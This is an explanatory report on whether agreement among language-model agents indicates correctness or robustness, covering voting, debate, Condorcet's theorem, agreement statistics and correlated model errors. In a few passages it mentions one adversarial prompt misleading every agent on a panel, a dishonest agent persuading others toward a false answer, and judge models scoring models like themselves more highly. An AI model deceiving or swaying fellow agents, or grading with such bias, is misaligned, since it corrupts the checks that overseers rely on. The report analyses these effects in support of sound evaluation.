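# Agreement among language-model agents as a measure of robustness

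## What agreement among agents is supposed to show

A language-model agent is a large language model, of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude, that a developer has set up to answer questions, carry out tasks or exchange messages with other models. Developers often put the same question to several agents and compare the answers. When the answers match, people tend to trust the result more than they would trust a single agent's answer. They also tend to trust the whole system more, because they expect several sound agents to outweigh one that is faulty or deceived. Whether this trust is deserved depends on how the agents came to agree, which people can't tell from the matching answers alone.

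A panel is a group of agents that answer the same question. Its members may be different models or repeated samples from one model. If they also send each other messages, they form a network. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) lists fact checking, code review and grading other models' output as growing uses for panels.

Suppose a pharmacy's software asks five agents whether a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, may take ibuprofen for a sprained ankle, and all five answer no. The panel is unanimous, and its agreement level, the share of agents that give the most common answer, is 100%. With one dissenter it would be 80%. The panel has also reached consensus, which means only that it has settled on one answer, whether the agents reached it separately or through discussion. Because consensus can arise either way, this report uses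 "first-round answer" for the answer an agent gives before it sees any other agent's.

### Three ways to a joint answer

The simplest panel is one model that answers the same question many times. A language model picks each next piece of text partly at random, so its reasoning and answers can vary. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) showed a model a few worked solutions, sampled 40 answers to a new problem, and kept the most frequent final answer, whatever the reasoning behind it. They hypothesized that different lines of correct reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, this method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5% to 74.4%.

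The same paper tied agreement to robustness, meaning how well a system's answers stay correct when some agents err, are misled or act against the group. When Wang and colleagues replaced the numbers in the prompt's worked solutions with random ones, the accuracy of a single answer from a second model, LaMDA-137B, fell from 17.1% to 14.9%, while a vote over 40 samples with the same damaged prompt reached 23.4%. The share of samples agreeing with the final answer also rose and fell with accuracy. They proposed low agreement as a sign that the model cannot answer reliably, which is more modest than treating high agreement as a sign that it can. Self-consistency remains a standard method, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents it with much the same figures.

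A developer can instead ask several different models once each and count the votes. The appeal is the same as for human reviewers, which Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* describes with an example: if three engineers check a bridge and agree, their conclusion is probably sound. On this view, different models have different blind spots.

In the third arrangement, the agents debate. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, had three copies of a ChatGPT model answer separately, then showed each copy the others' answers and reasoning and asked it for an updated answer. There was no judge, unlike in a 2018 proposal for AI debate, where agents argued before a human. On 100 arithmetic expressions, a single agent scored 67.0%, a majority vote 69.0% and a two-round debate 81.8%. On 100 grade-school problems, the scores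 were 77.0%, 81.0% and 85.0%, with reported margins of about four points either way, so the grade-school result is much weaker evidence for debate. In some debates, every agent began with a wrong answer and the group ended with the right one, which a vote on the initial answers could not have produced. But Du and colleagues also described the agents as "agreeable", and some debates settled on a wrong answer that the agents then confidently affirmed.

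Some systems combine voting with discussion and use agreement to decide when to stop. In the medical system of *Collaborative intelligence in AI*, a council of GPT-4 instances answers questions from the United States medical licensing exam. If the members agree, the system issues their answer. If they differ, a facilitator program summarises the competing reasoning, frames a question about it and asks the council again. It is sensible to reserve further discussion for questions on which the members disagree, but it means that the system issues a unanimous wrong answer without re-examining it.

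### Four conclusions from one number

Someone who sees five agents advise against the ibuprofen might conclude that the answer is right. They might also conclude that the system is stable, so the answer would be the same if the question were asked again tomorrow or reworded, or if one agent were removed. A security engineer might take the agreement as a sign that nobody has manipulated the panel, since an attacker would have had to mislead all five agents. A sceptic might conclude that the agents are simply alike, perhaps because all five are the same model.

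The agreement level measures only how many answers match, not how the agents reached them. If five agents give the same answer, they score 100% whatever the reason. They may have consulted different sources and reasoned correctly, or they may all have absorbed the same popular belief in training, true or false. They may also have all retrieved the same doctored web page, or four of them may have followed the first.

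Whether agreement supports any of the four conclusions depends on how likely that agreement would have been if the conclusion were false. Five identical copies of a model that always gives the same answer to a given question will agree on every question, including the ones they get wrong, so their agreement is no more evidence that an answer is correct than a single copy's answer would be. It does show that the copies are alike and that their output is stable, though stable output can still be wrong.

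Unanimity is likewise evidence against manipulation only if an attack would have reached some agents and missed others. Gradient Institute notes that a single adversarial prompt can trigger the same failure in every agent built on similar models, and advises treating unanimous agreement in ambiguous or novel situations as a potential warning sign. If a dishonest agent is arguing for a false answer, growing agreement may even mean that it is persuading the others.

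### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for trusting a majority goes back to a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets out its two conditions in modern form. The first is competence, which means that each voter is right with the same probability p, and p is greater than one half. The second is independence, which means that learning that one voter is right does not change the probability that another is. If both conditions hold, the probability that the majority is right rises towards 1 as the panel grows (through odd sizes, to avoid ties). Similarly, a coin biased towards heads becomes more likely to land heads on most tosses as the number of tosses grows.

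Suppose five independent agents are each right on 70% of yes/no questions. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are:

- All five are right with probability 0.7⁵ = 0.168.
- Exactly four are right with probability 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360, since any one of the five could be the one that errs.
- Exactly three are right with probability 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309, since there are ten ways to choose the two that err.

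These add up to 0.837, so a majority vote among five agents that are each right 70% of the time is right 83.7% of the time. With nine such agents the figure is 90.1%, and with twenty-one it is 97.4%. When agents fail the competence condition, voting lowers accuracy. Five agents that are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 31.7% of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further.

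Those figures describe the panel before anyone has seen the votes. Once the votes are in, the split carries information of its own.

| Split | How often it occurs | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.1% | 98.6% |
| 4–1 | 38.9% | 92.7% |
| 3–2 | 44.1% | 70.0% |

The panel is unanimous on about 17% of questions, and a unanimous answer is right 98.6% of the time. A 3–2 majority is right only as often as a single agent. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the general rule that a majority with a margin of d votes is right with probability 1/(1 + (q/p)^d), where q = 1 − p. For a given p, only the margin matters, so an 8–6 majority of such advisers is right 84.5% of the time, the same as a 2–0 majority.

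People impressed by unanimity have roughly the 98.6% figure in mind, but that figure depends entirely on the agents being independent. If the five agents were identical copies, they would agree on every question and be right on 70% of them.

Agents are not independent just because they can't talk to each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, voters who never meet still share causes such as evidence, concepts, methods or distracting conditions, and a shared cause that misleads one voter tends to mislead the rest. For language models, possible shared causes include overlapping training text, a document that every agent retrieves, and a badly worded prompt that goes to the whole panel.

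Holding the shared causes fixed often restores independence among the votes. But voters must then be competent in each set of circumstances separately, including misleading ones, where they usually are not. The entry calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence, and for that reason rejects the idea that a big enough group becomes infallible.

Self-consistency shows the tension clearly. Once the question and the prompt are fixed, each sample from a model is a separate random draw, so independence holds. But the model's chance of being right differs from question to question. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time on four-fifths of yes/no questions and 10% of the time on the remaining fifth, where a common misconception misleads it. Its average accuracy is still 70%. More samples establish more precisely which answer the model prefers, so the vote becomes almost certainly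 right on the first group and almost certainly wrong on the second, and accuracy levels off at 80%.

With more than two options, a vote can do better than Condorcet's condition suggests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes that the correct answer can still win when each model is right only 30% of the time, provided that the wrong answers are spread over many alternatives. But models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

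Voting can still be useful when independence fails. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), which classifies speakers in recordings of city council meetings, cites Condorcet for a vote among three classifiers but acknowledges that all three run on the same model. Only 24–30% of each classifier's errors were unique to it; the rest were shared with at least one of the others. The vote was still more accurate than any individual classifier, at 87.7%. But because the errors were not independent, applying the theorem to the classifiers' individual accuracies would not have given a reliable probability that the vote was correct.

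### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers debated this forty years ago. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from one specification, the programs run side by side, and a voter selects the majority output. If the programs fail independently, two of them will very rarely fail on the same input. Some advocates went further and proposed testing safety-critical software by running two versions on large numbers of inputs and treating every matching output as correct without checking it. By then the Airbus A310 used a pair of programs to control its slats and flaps, but a mismatch only disconnected the system and left the crew to use backup procedures.

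Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption statistically. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs, nine at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine, for a simplified anti-missile system that reads radar points and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases. The sets differed so that the screening would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and recorded a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from those of a heavily tested reference program.

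Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23, including those six, succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, where independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 126. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities shared faults, which is evidence against a common teacher as the cause. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification either, which an earlier experiment had helped to clean up. The faults were mistakes that competent people make when a particular part of a problem is hard. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases on a computer with limited precision. Others forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees.

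Supporters of the technique, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students, objected that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that nobody had shown this. They added that a NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, had since reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson with twenty programs written under a method close to the one the critics recommended.

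According to the reply, a single program failed at an average rate of 0.0007 and a vote of three programs at 0.00004, an improvement of about seventeen times. If the programs had failed independently at the individual rates from the 1986 paper, the three-program rate would have been about 0.000001. A designer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the failure rate of the vote by a factor of more than thirty. Knight and Leveson claimed only that the reliability of N-version programming may fall short of what independence predicts, not that the method does not work.

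In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to five coding systems running 23 models, asked for programs in three languages, and kept the 48 programs that passed the 200-case screen. Across a million inputs, at least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, against an expected 115. The most common mistake was again geometrical: many programs drew the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle enclosing them. Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of the improvement came at the extreme, where the worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst trio 419. At the 95th percentile, a single program failed 429 times and a trio 419, because voting corrected mistakes that only one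 program made but did almost nothing about the mistake that many shared.

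## Recording the answers and computing agreement

Knight and Leveson could count coincident failures because they recorded the outcome of every program on every input. Interpreting agreement among agents requires a similar record. If a system keeps only the winning answer, nobody can work out later how many agents gave it, which agents tend to err together, or whether they agreed before or after they exchanged messages.

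### What to record

Each agent should answer in its own session. The system should store these first-round answers before any discussion starts, because nobody can reconstruct afterwards what an agent would have answered alone.

The record for each answer includes the model and its version, the full prompt, the temperature (which controls how random the model's word choice is) and any documents the agent retrieved. If the record omits the documents, two agents that give the same answer after reading the same web page look like two separate confirmations. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, argue for comparing complete configurations, including memory, tools and interaction history, because the model is only one part of an agent.

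The log should hold both the model name that the developer requested and the identifier that the provider returned, because different names can lead to the same model. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) used a provider's service under two names, deepseek-chat and deepseek-reasoner. The identifiers returned with the answers showed that both names led to the same model build, run in two modes.

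A simple layout is a table with one row per question and one column per agent. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) uses this layout for eleven models, adds columns for the majority label and the consistency of the votes, and breaks ties by alphabetical order. The tie rule is arbitrary but documented. If the developer samples each model several times, every sample needs its own entry, since a model that varies between two answers is different from one that always gives the same answer.

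Some agents will refuse, crash or return something unreadable, and the developer has to decide in advance how to count them. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, give such responses no vote. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of legal documents, keeps them in the denominator and returns a decision only if more than half of all responses have the same label. If three agents out of five answer "no" and two return nothing, the agreement level is 100% if the developer drops the blanks and 60% if the developer counts them.

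If the agents then discuss the question, the system should save the answers and messages from every later round without overwriting the first-round answers. It also needs a fixed definition of a final answer. Shao scored 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle and found full consensus in 24% of them when counting silent members' last recorded selections, but in 57% when counting only people who had posted at least one message. About a fifth of the participants never posted. Agents rarely stay silent, but when one times out partway through a discussion, the same question arises of whether to count its last answer.

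### When two answers count as the same

On a multiple-choice question, one agent may give an option's letter while another writes out its text, which *General-Reasoner* (2025) found to be a cause of mismatches. If the developer shuffles the options between agents, the same letter can refer to different options, so the record should hold the content of the chosen option. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) puts each question to a model in eight different presentations and counts the result as unanimous only when the model selects the same candidate all eight times.

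Giving agents a list of options can also create agreement. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a test where most questions have ten options and guessing yields about 10%. Two agents may therefore choose the same option because its wording makes it stand out, whatever they know about the subject.

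The same mathematical value can be written correctly in many ways, so the rule for matching answers can change both the winning answer and the agreement level. Suppose five agents answer a probability question with 1/2, 0.5, 50%, 1/3 and 1/3. If a program compares the raw text, 1/3 wins with 40% agreement, but if it recognises equal values, one half wins with 60%. *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score* (2026) analyses this weakness of exact-match voting, in which a majority that agrees in meaning loses because its members phrase the answer differently.

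Most evidence on matching comes from programs that compare a model's answer with a known correct one. Comparing two agents' answers works the same way, with one agent's answer in place of the correct one. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three programs that apply handwritten rules. More than 99% of the answers these programs accepted were correct, but on average they rejected 14% of correct answers. Such rules often fail to match equivalent answers such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes".

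A language model can do the matching instead, but it may accept too many wrong answers. On 500 mathematics problems in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none, while a model wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168. Huang and colleagues combined the two methods, applying the rules first and using a model to check only the answers that the rules rejected. This hybrid recognised about three percentage points more of the correct answers than the rules alone, and more than 98% of the answers it accepted were right.

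Free text leaves the most room for judgement. Suppose the five agents in the pharmacy example reply:

- "No."
- "No, take paracetamol instead."
- "No, the bleeding risk is too high."
- "Only if your doctor approves."
- "Not without asking your doctor."

All five strings differ, so exact matching gives an agreement level of 20%. Separating an unconditional "no" from a conditional one gives 60%. Classifying the answers only by whether the patient should hold off for now gives 100%. Each rule is defensible, and the right choice depends on what the pharmacy will do with the answer.

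*C³PO* (2026), a test of multimodal models, normalises the text and looks for an exact match, then asks a model whether the remaining pairs mean the same thing. The matching model should judge only whether two answers are equivalent, not whether they are correct. On mathematics problems, Chandak and colleagues found that a 1.7-billion-parameter model was almost perfect at comparing answers with a reference, while a 671-billion-parameter model did much worse at judging correctness without one. Long or loosely worded answers remain difficult. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), three models graded free responses about the news and disagreed mostly over paraphrases and answers that included extra explanation.

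A matching model may also treat answers A and B as equivalent, and B and C as equivalent, but not A and C. The developer then needs a grouping rule, such as comparing each new answer with one representative of each existing group. It is best to settle such rules before anyone looks at the answer key, check a sample by hand, and report agreement under both a strict and a loose rule if the two results differ much.

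### Measures that need no answer key

Once the answers have been grouped, three statistics describe the vote on a single question. Let n be the number of agents and n_a the number that give answer a.

- Agreement level = (largest n_a) / n.
- Mean pairwise agreement = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)]. This is the share of pairs of agents whose answers match.
- Vote entropy = −Σ (n_a/n) log₂(n_a/n). It is zero for a unanimous panel and rises as the votes spread over more answers.

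| Votes of five agents | Agreement level | Mean pairwise agreement | Vote entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 4–1 | 80% | 60% | 0.72 |
| 3–2 | 60% | 40% | 0.97 |
| 3–1–1 | 60% | 30% | 1.37 |

The last two rows have the same agreement level, but they differ in how the dissenters answered. In the 3–2 split, both dissenters gave the same answer, so there is one serious alternative to the majority answer, while in the 3–1–1 split they also disagreed with each other. Averaging any of these statistics over many questions describes the panel as a whole.

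None of them allows for agreement by chance, which is a serious problem when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose two agents screen 100 messages for dangerous content. Each flags five, and they never flag the same one. They still agree on 90 messages, because both leave those 90 alone. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two raters who use the same set of labels, corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

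P_o is the observed agreement, and P_e is the agreement expected if the two raters assigned labels independently, each at its usual rates. Here P_e is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so kappa is about −0.05. Although the two agents give the same label 90% of the time, they do not agree on which messages are dangerous.

Fleiss' kappa applies the same formula to larger panels. P_o becomes the share of agent pairs that agree, averaged over all questions, and P_e becomes Σ p_c², where p_c is the share of all votes that went to label c.

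Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible still because it can handle missing votes and ordered scales, as *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains. Alpha is defined as α = 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the average difference between two ratings of the same item and D_e is the average difference between two ratings drawn from the whole pool. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance level. On a scale from 1 to 5, the analyst can use squared differences, so that a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16.

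These corrections can be too large. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that kappa and alpha may be low when nearly every label is the same, even though the judges usually match, so it also reports raw agreement. The gap between raw agreement and alpha was large in *Rating Roulette* (2025), where human judges of chatbot answers had a raw agreement of 0.827 and an alpha of 0.478.

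Kappa and alpha also assume that a label means the same thing on every item, as "safe" and "unsafe" do. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that the letters in a multiple-choice test have no fixed meaning, because the options can appear in any order. They argue that for questions with right and wrong answers, the correction for chance agreement should be based on the models' accuracy.

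### Two models on 100 questions

Take two models, A and B, that answer 100 questions with four options each.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 85 | 5 |
| A wrong | 5 | 5 |

On four of the five questions that both get wrong, they pick the same wrong option, so their raw agreement is 85 + 4 = 89%. Most of that agreement comes from accuracy alone, so it doesn't show that they are nearly the same model. Each is right 90% of the time, so even if their errors were independent, both would be right on 81% of the questions. Matching wrong answers would add about a third of a percentage point.

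Raw agreement can even rank pairs of models in the wrong order. Suppose two weaker models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. Both are right on 50 and both are wrong on 30, and they choose the same wrong option on 28 of those 30. Their raw agreement is only 78%, although their mistakes overlap far more than those of A and B.

To see the overlap, one has to look at the errors, which requires known correct answers. The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes/no records, here "wrong" or "right" on each question:

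φ = (both right × both wrong − only A right × only B right) / √(A right × A wrong × B right × B wrong)

For A and B, phi is (85 × 5 − 5 × 5) / √(90 × 10 × 90 × 10) = 400/900 = 0.44. For the weaker pair, it is 0.58. A phi of 0 means the models err independently, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same questions.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a closely related measure, error consistency, to compare image classifiers with people. It is Cohen's kappa computed on the right/wrong records, and it equals phi when the two accuracies are equal. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, proved that in this case it can be read as a copying rate, so a value of 0.44 is what one would see if B copied A's result on 44% of the questions and was otherwise right or wrong independently.

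Both statistics are hard to interpret when the models' accuracies differ. If one model is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, phi cannot exceed 0.41, even when the weaker model misses every question that the stronger one misses. If both models are perfect, there are no errors to compare and both statistics are undefined.

When the answers are quantities, analysts can correlate the size and direction of the agents' errors, but a few questions with extreme values may dominate the result. For small models estimating rough magnitudes, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.83, which drops to 0.64–0.67 with methods that limit the influence of extreme values.

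### Giving the same wrong answer

Phi counts two models as alike whenever both are wrong, even if they give different wrong answers. The difference matters for a vote, which scattered mistakes seldom win. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore measure agreement when both models are wrong:

agreement when both are wrong = (questions with the same wrong answer) / (questions that both get wrong)

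For A and B this is 4/5, or 80%. If each wrong model chose at random among the three wrong options, the figure would be one third. The chance level for a question with k options is 1/(k − 1), and the chance level for a set of questions is the average over them. This average is 0.127 on one of the leaderboards Kim and colleagues analysed, where most questions have ten options. The measure also works outside multiple choice. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) applies it, under the name "error coincidence", to pairs of incorrect formal specifications, and counts a match when they are equivalent in meaning.

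Models that have nothing else in common may still pick the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict, because test writers design some wrong options to be tempting. Tieman and Markou instead base the chance level on the other models in their study, calculating for each question how often two of those models pick the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They also divide by all cases in which at least one of the two models is wrong, which is a larger number. This gives A and B a score of 4/15, or 27%, from the same data that give 80% above, so it helps to check the denominator before comparing figures from different papers.

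### CAPA

Goel and colleagues designed CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement) to combine these considerations in one number. It accounts for accuracy, counts different wrong answers as disagreement, and uses the probabilities a model assigns to the options instead of only its top choice. If one model assigns 49% and 51% to two options and another assigns 51% and 49%, their probabilities are almost identical, but a record of their top choices would show complete disagreement.

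The calculation has three steps.

1. Observed agreement, c_obs. For each question, multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products, then average over all questions. The result is how often the models would match if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities.
2. Chance agreement, c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × m. Here p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and m is the average of 1/(k − 1) over the questions.
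3. CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

A CAPA of zero means the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and higher values mean their mistakes are more alike. Many commercial services don't reveal probabilities, so the analyst gives the chosen option a probability of 1 and the others 0. For A and B, c_obs is then 0.89 and c_exp is 0.81 + 0.01/3 = 0.813, so CAPA is 0.41. The weaker pair scores 0.63.

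For free-text answers, Goel and colleagues drop the second term of c_exp, because two models are very unlikely to give the same wrong answer by chance without a list of options. For panels of more than two models, they average c_obs and c_exp over all pairs before the last step.

CAPA also has weaknesses. Its chance term assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the incorrect options, so the score rises on tests with many tempting wrong options. When CAPA is computed from the models' output probabilities, two identical copies of an unsure model score below 1, because independent draws from the same distribution often differ. A single score also cannot distinguish models that fail on the same questions from models that give the same wrong answers when they fail.

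### How little five shared errors establish

The figure of 80% for A and B comes from five questions. With one more or one fewer match, it would have been 100% or 60%. An exact 95% confidence interval for four out of five runs from 28% to 99%, which includes the chance level of one third. If the wrong options are tempting enough that unrelated models give the same answer 70% of the time, they would match on at least four of five questions in more than half of all such tests.

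With 100 shared errors, the margin around 80% would shrink to about eight points either way. But A and B share an error on only one question in twenty, so collecting 100 would take about 2,000 questions. Accurate models are the hardest to compare this way because they make so few mistakes.

Phi uses all 100 questions, but a few answers can change it a lot too. With the same accuracies and three shared errors instead of five, it would be 0.22, half its value. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% interval for error consistency still spanned about 0.2 with 400 trials. They recommend bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing questions from the test at random, with replacement, and recomputing the statistic to see how much it varies. Each draw has to keep all the agents' answers to a question together. When the result is an average over many pairs of models, the pairs are not independent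 either. Tieman and Markou studied 38 models, which form 703 pairs, but each model appears in 37 of those pairs, so they resample whole models.

A mistake in the answer key can also look like a shared error, because two models that both give the right answer are both marked wrong. In the study of rough estimates, an audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having a faulty answer, although removing them changed the shared error only slightly. At that rate, a test of 100 questions would contain five or six suspect ones, enough to account for every error that A and B share. With so few cases, someone should read each one before drawing conclusions about the models.

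### Choosing a statistic

Nobody has an answer key for live questions, so a developer can compute only the measures that don't need one. The developer has to measure the overlap in errors beforehand, on test questions that resemble the live ones, because identifying errors requires a key.

| What the reader wants to know | Statistic | Needs correct answers? |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the panel backs the leading answer? | Agreement level, with the number of agents | No |
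| How often do two agents on the panel match? | Mean pairwise agreement | No |
| Do the dissenters back one rival answer or several? | Vote entropy | No |
| Do two agents apply fixed labels alike? | Cohen's kappa, with raw agreement beside it | No |
| Do more than two agents apply fixed labels alike? | Fleiss' kappa, with raw agreement beside it | No |
| Do agents agree when votes are missing or the labels form a scale? | Krippendorff's alpha | No |
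| Do two models fail on the same questions? | Phi, with both accuracies | Yes |
| When both fail, do they give the same wrong answer? | Agreement when both are wrong, with the number of shared errors | Yes |
| How similar are two models once accuracy is taken into account? | CAPA | Yes, for the chance term |

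## How shared training and architecture affect agreement

Language models from different developers often give the same wrong answers. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) compared the published answers of 37 models on MMLU-Pro. For each pair of models, it compared how often the two agreed when both were wrong with the rate expected from random choice. The least similar pair was about three standard deviations above the random rate, and the median pair was about thirteen above. When Bradley grouped the models by these overlaps, Anthropic's models clustered together, as did Meta's Llama models.

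Every pair had at least 994 shared errors, so chance is not a serious explanation. But with so many questions, even a modest overlap is many standard deviations above what random choice would produce, so these figures establish that the overlap exists but don't measure its size.

### Shared errors among more than 350 models

Kim and colleagues measured the overlap in three sets of data. The first contained 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The second contained answers from 71 open and commercial models to 14,042 four-option questions, from Stanford's public Helm leaderboard. For the third, they asked 20 models to rate, from 1 to 10, how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand for comparison.

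When two models on the Hugging Face leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% for random choice. On Helm, the figures were 60% and 33.3%. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of the pairs on Helm exceeded the random level. The résumé ratings have no wrong options to compare, so Kim and colleagues correlated the differences between each model's ratings and the human ones.

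They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature of a pair adds to its shared errors, holding the other features fixed. The table gives percentage points for the leaderboards and correlations for the résumés.

| | Hugging Face | Helm | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated models of average accuracy | 39.8% | 60.2% | 0.65 |
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 | +0.02 (not significant) |
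| Same base architecture | +7.6 | no data | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate | +5.0 | +13.6 | +0.09 |

On Helm, how often two models make the same error depends far more on their accuracy than on whether they come from the same company. The regression predicts that two accurate models from different companies will give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both get wrong, compared with about 62% for two average models from the same company. A developer who builds a panel from the best model of each company may therefore get less variety than they would expect from using different companies.

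The regression describes an association and cannot show what makes accurate models alike. It explains only 34% of the variation between pairs on Hugging Face and 61% on Helm. The 60,726 Hugging Face pairs come from 349 models, so the estimates are probably less precise than their small standard errors imply.

Some pairs agreed much more than the averages. Two Llama models, one of which also processes images, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong, which is unsurprising given their common origin. But Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, matched on 99.87%. Both were wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, or roughly 3,100, so they gave different wrong answers on only about four. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. A common origin seems the most natural explanation, although a mix-up in the leaderboard's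 records would produce the same result.

Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Every model may have been right to reject some of those applicants, so shared errors may not account for the full 20%. The result still shows that applicants gain little variety by applying to employers that use different models.

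### Capability and the choice of a judge

Goel and colleagues found the same link between accuracy and similarity with CAPA, which corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its own group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

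Similarity between models matters when one agent checks another's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from up to 39 models, without showing the judges the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B gave the smaller Qwen2.5-7B a score of 71% and Llama-3.1-70B 67%, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, at 51% against 41%.

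Accurate models tend to resemble a capable judge, so a judge's preference for similar models could partly reflect their quality. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score remained significant for all nine judges, ranging from 0.35 to 0.65. Kim and colleagues found a related effect when they used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. The weaker models looked more accurate than they were, because any error they shared with the judge counted as correct.

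*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that errors are about as correlated between judges from different providers as between judges from the same provider. Choosing a judge from another company may therefore not solve the problem of correlated errors.

### Forecasts of real events

Language models can also make correlated errors on forecasting questions, which are less artificial than exam questions. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes/no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Their errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini.

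The events had already happened, some as early as 2019, so the outcomes may have been in the models' training data. Spiro flagged 27.1% of the questions as probable leaks because all three models were right and extremely confident. Removing those questions raised the average correlation only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.78. However, the flagging rule misses questions whose outcomes only one or two of the models had learned.

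The formula has a more serious problem. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Both models' errors on a question therefore include the same outcome, which makes them correlate even if the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose 40% of the events happen, and two forecasters pick probabilities at random, independently of each other and of the events, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The variance of the outcomes is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and the variance of each set of forecasts is 0.04, so the forecasters' errors correlate at 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.04) = 0.86, which is higher than any of the three correlations between the models.

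The high correlations are therefore weak evidence that the models share biases. Spiro contrasts them with correlations of 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters, but the comparison is fair only if the human figures come from the same formula. Computing the correlation separately for events that happened and events that did not would remove the effect of the outcome.

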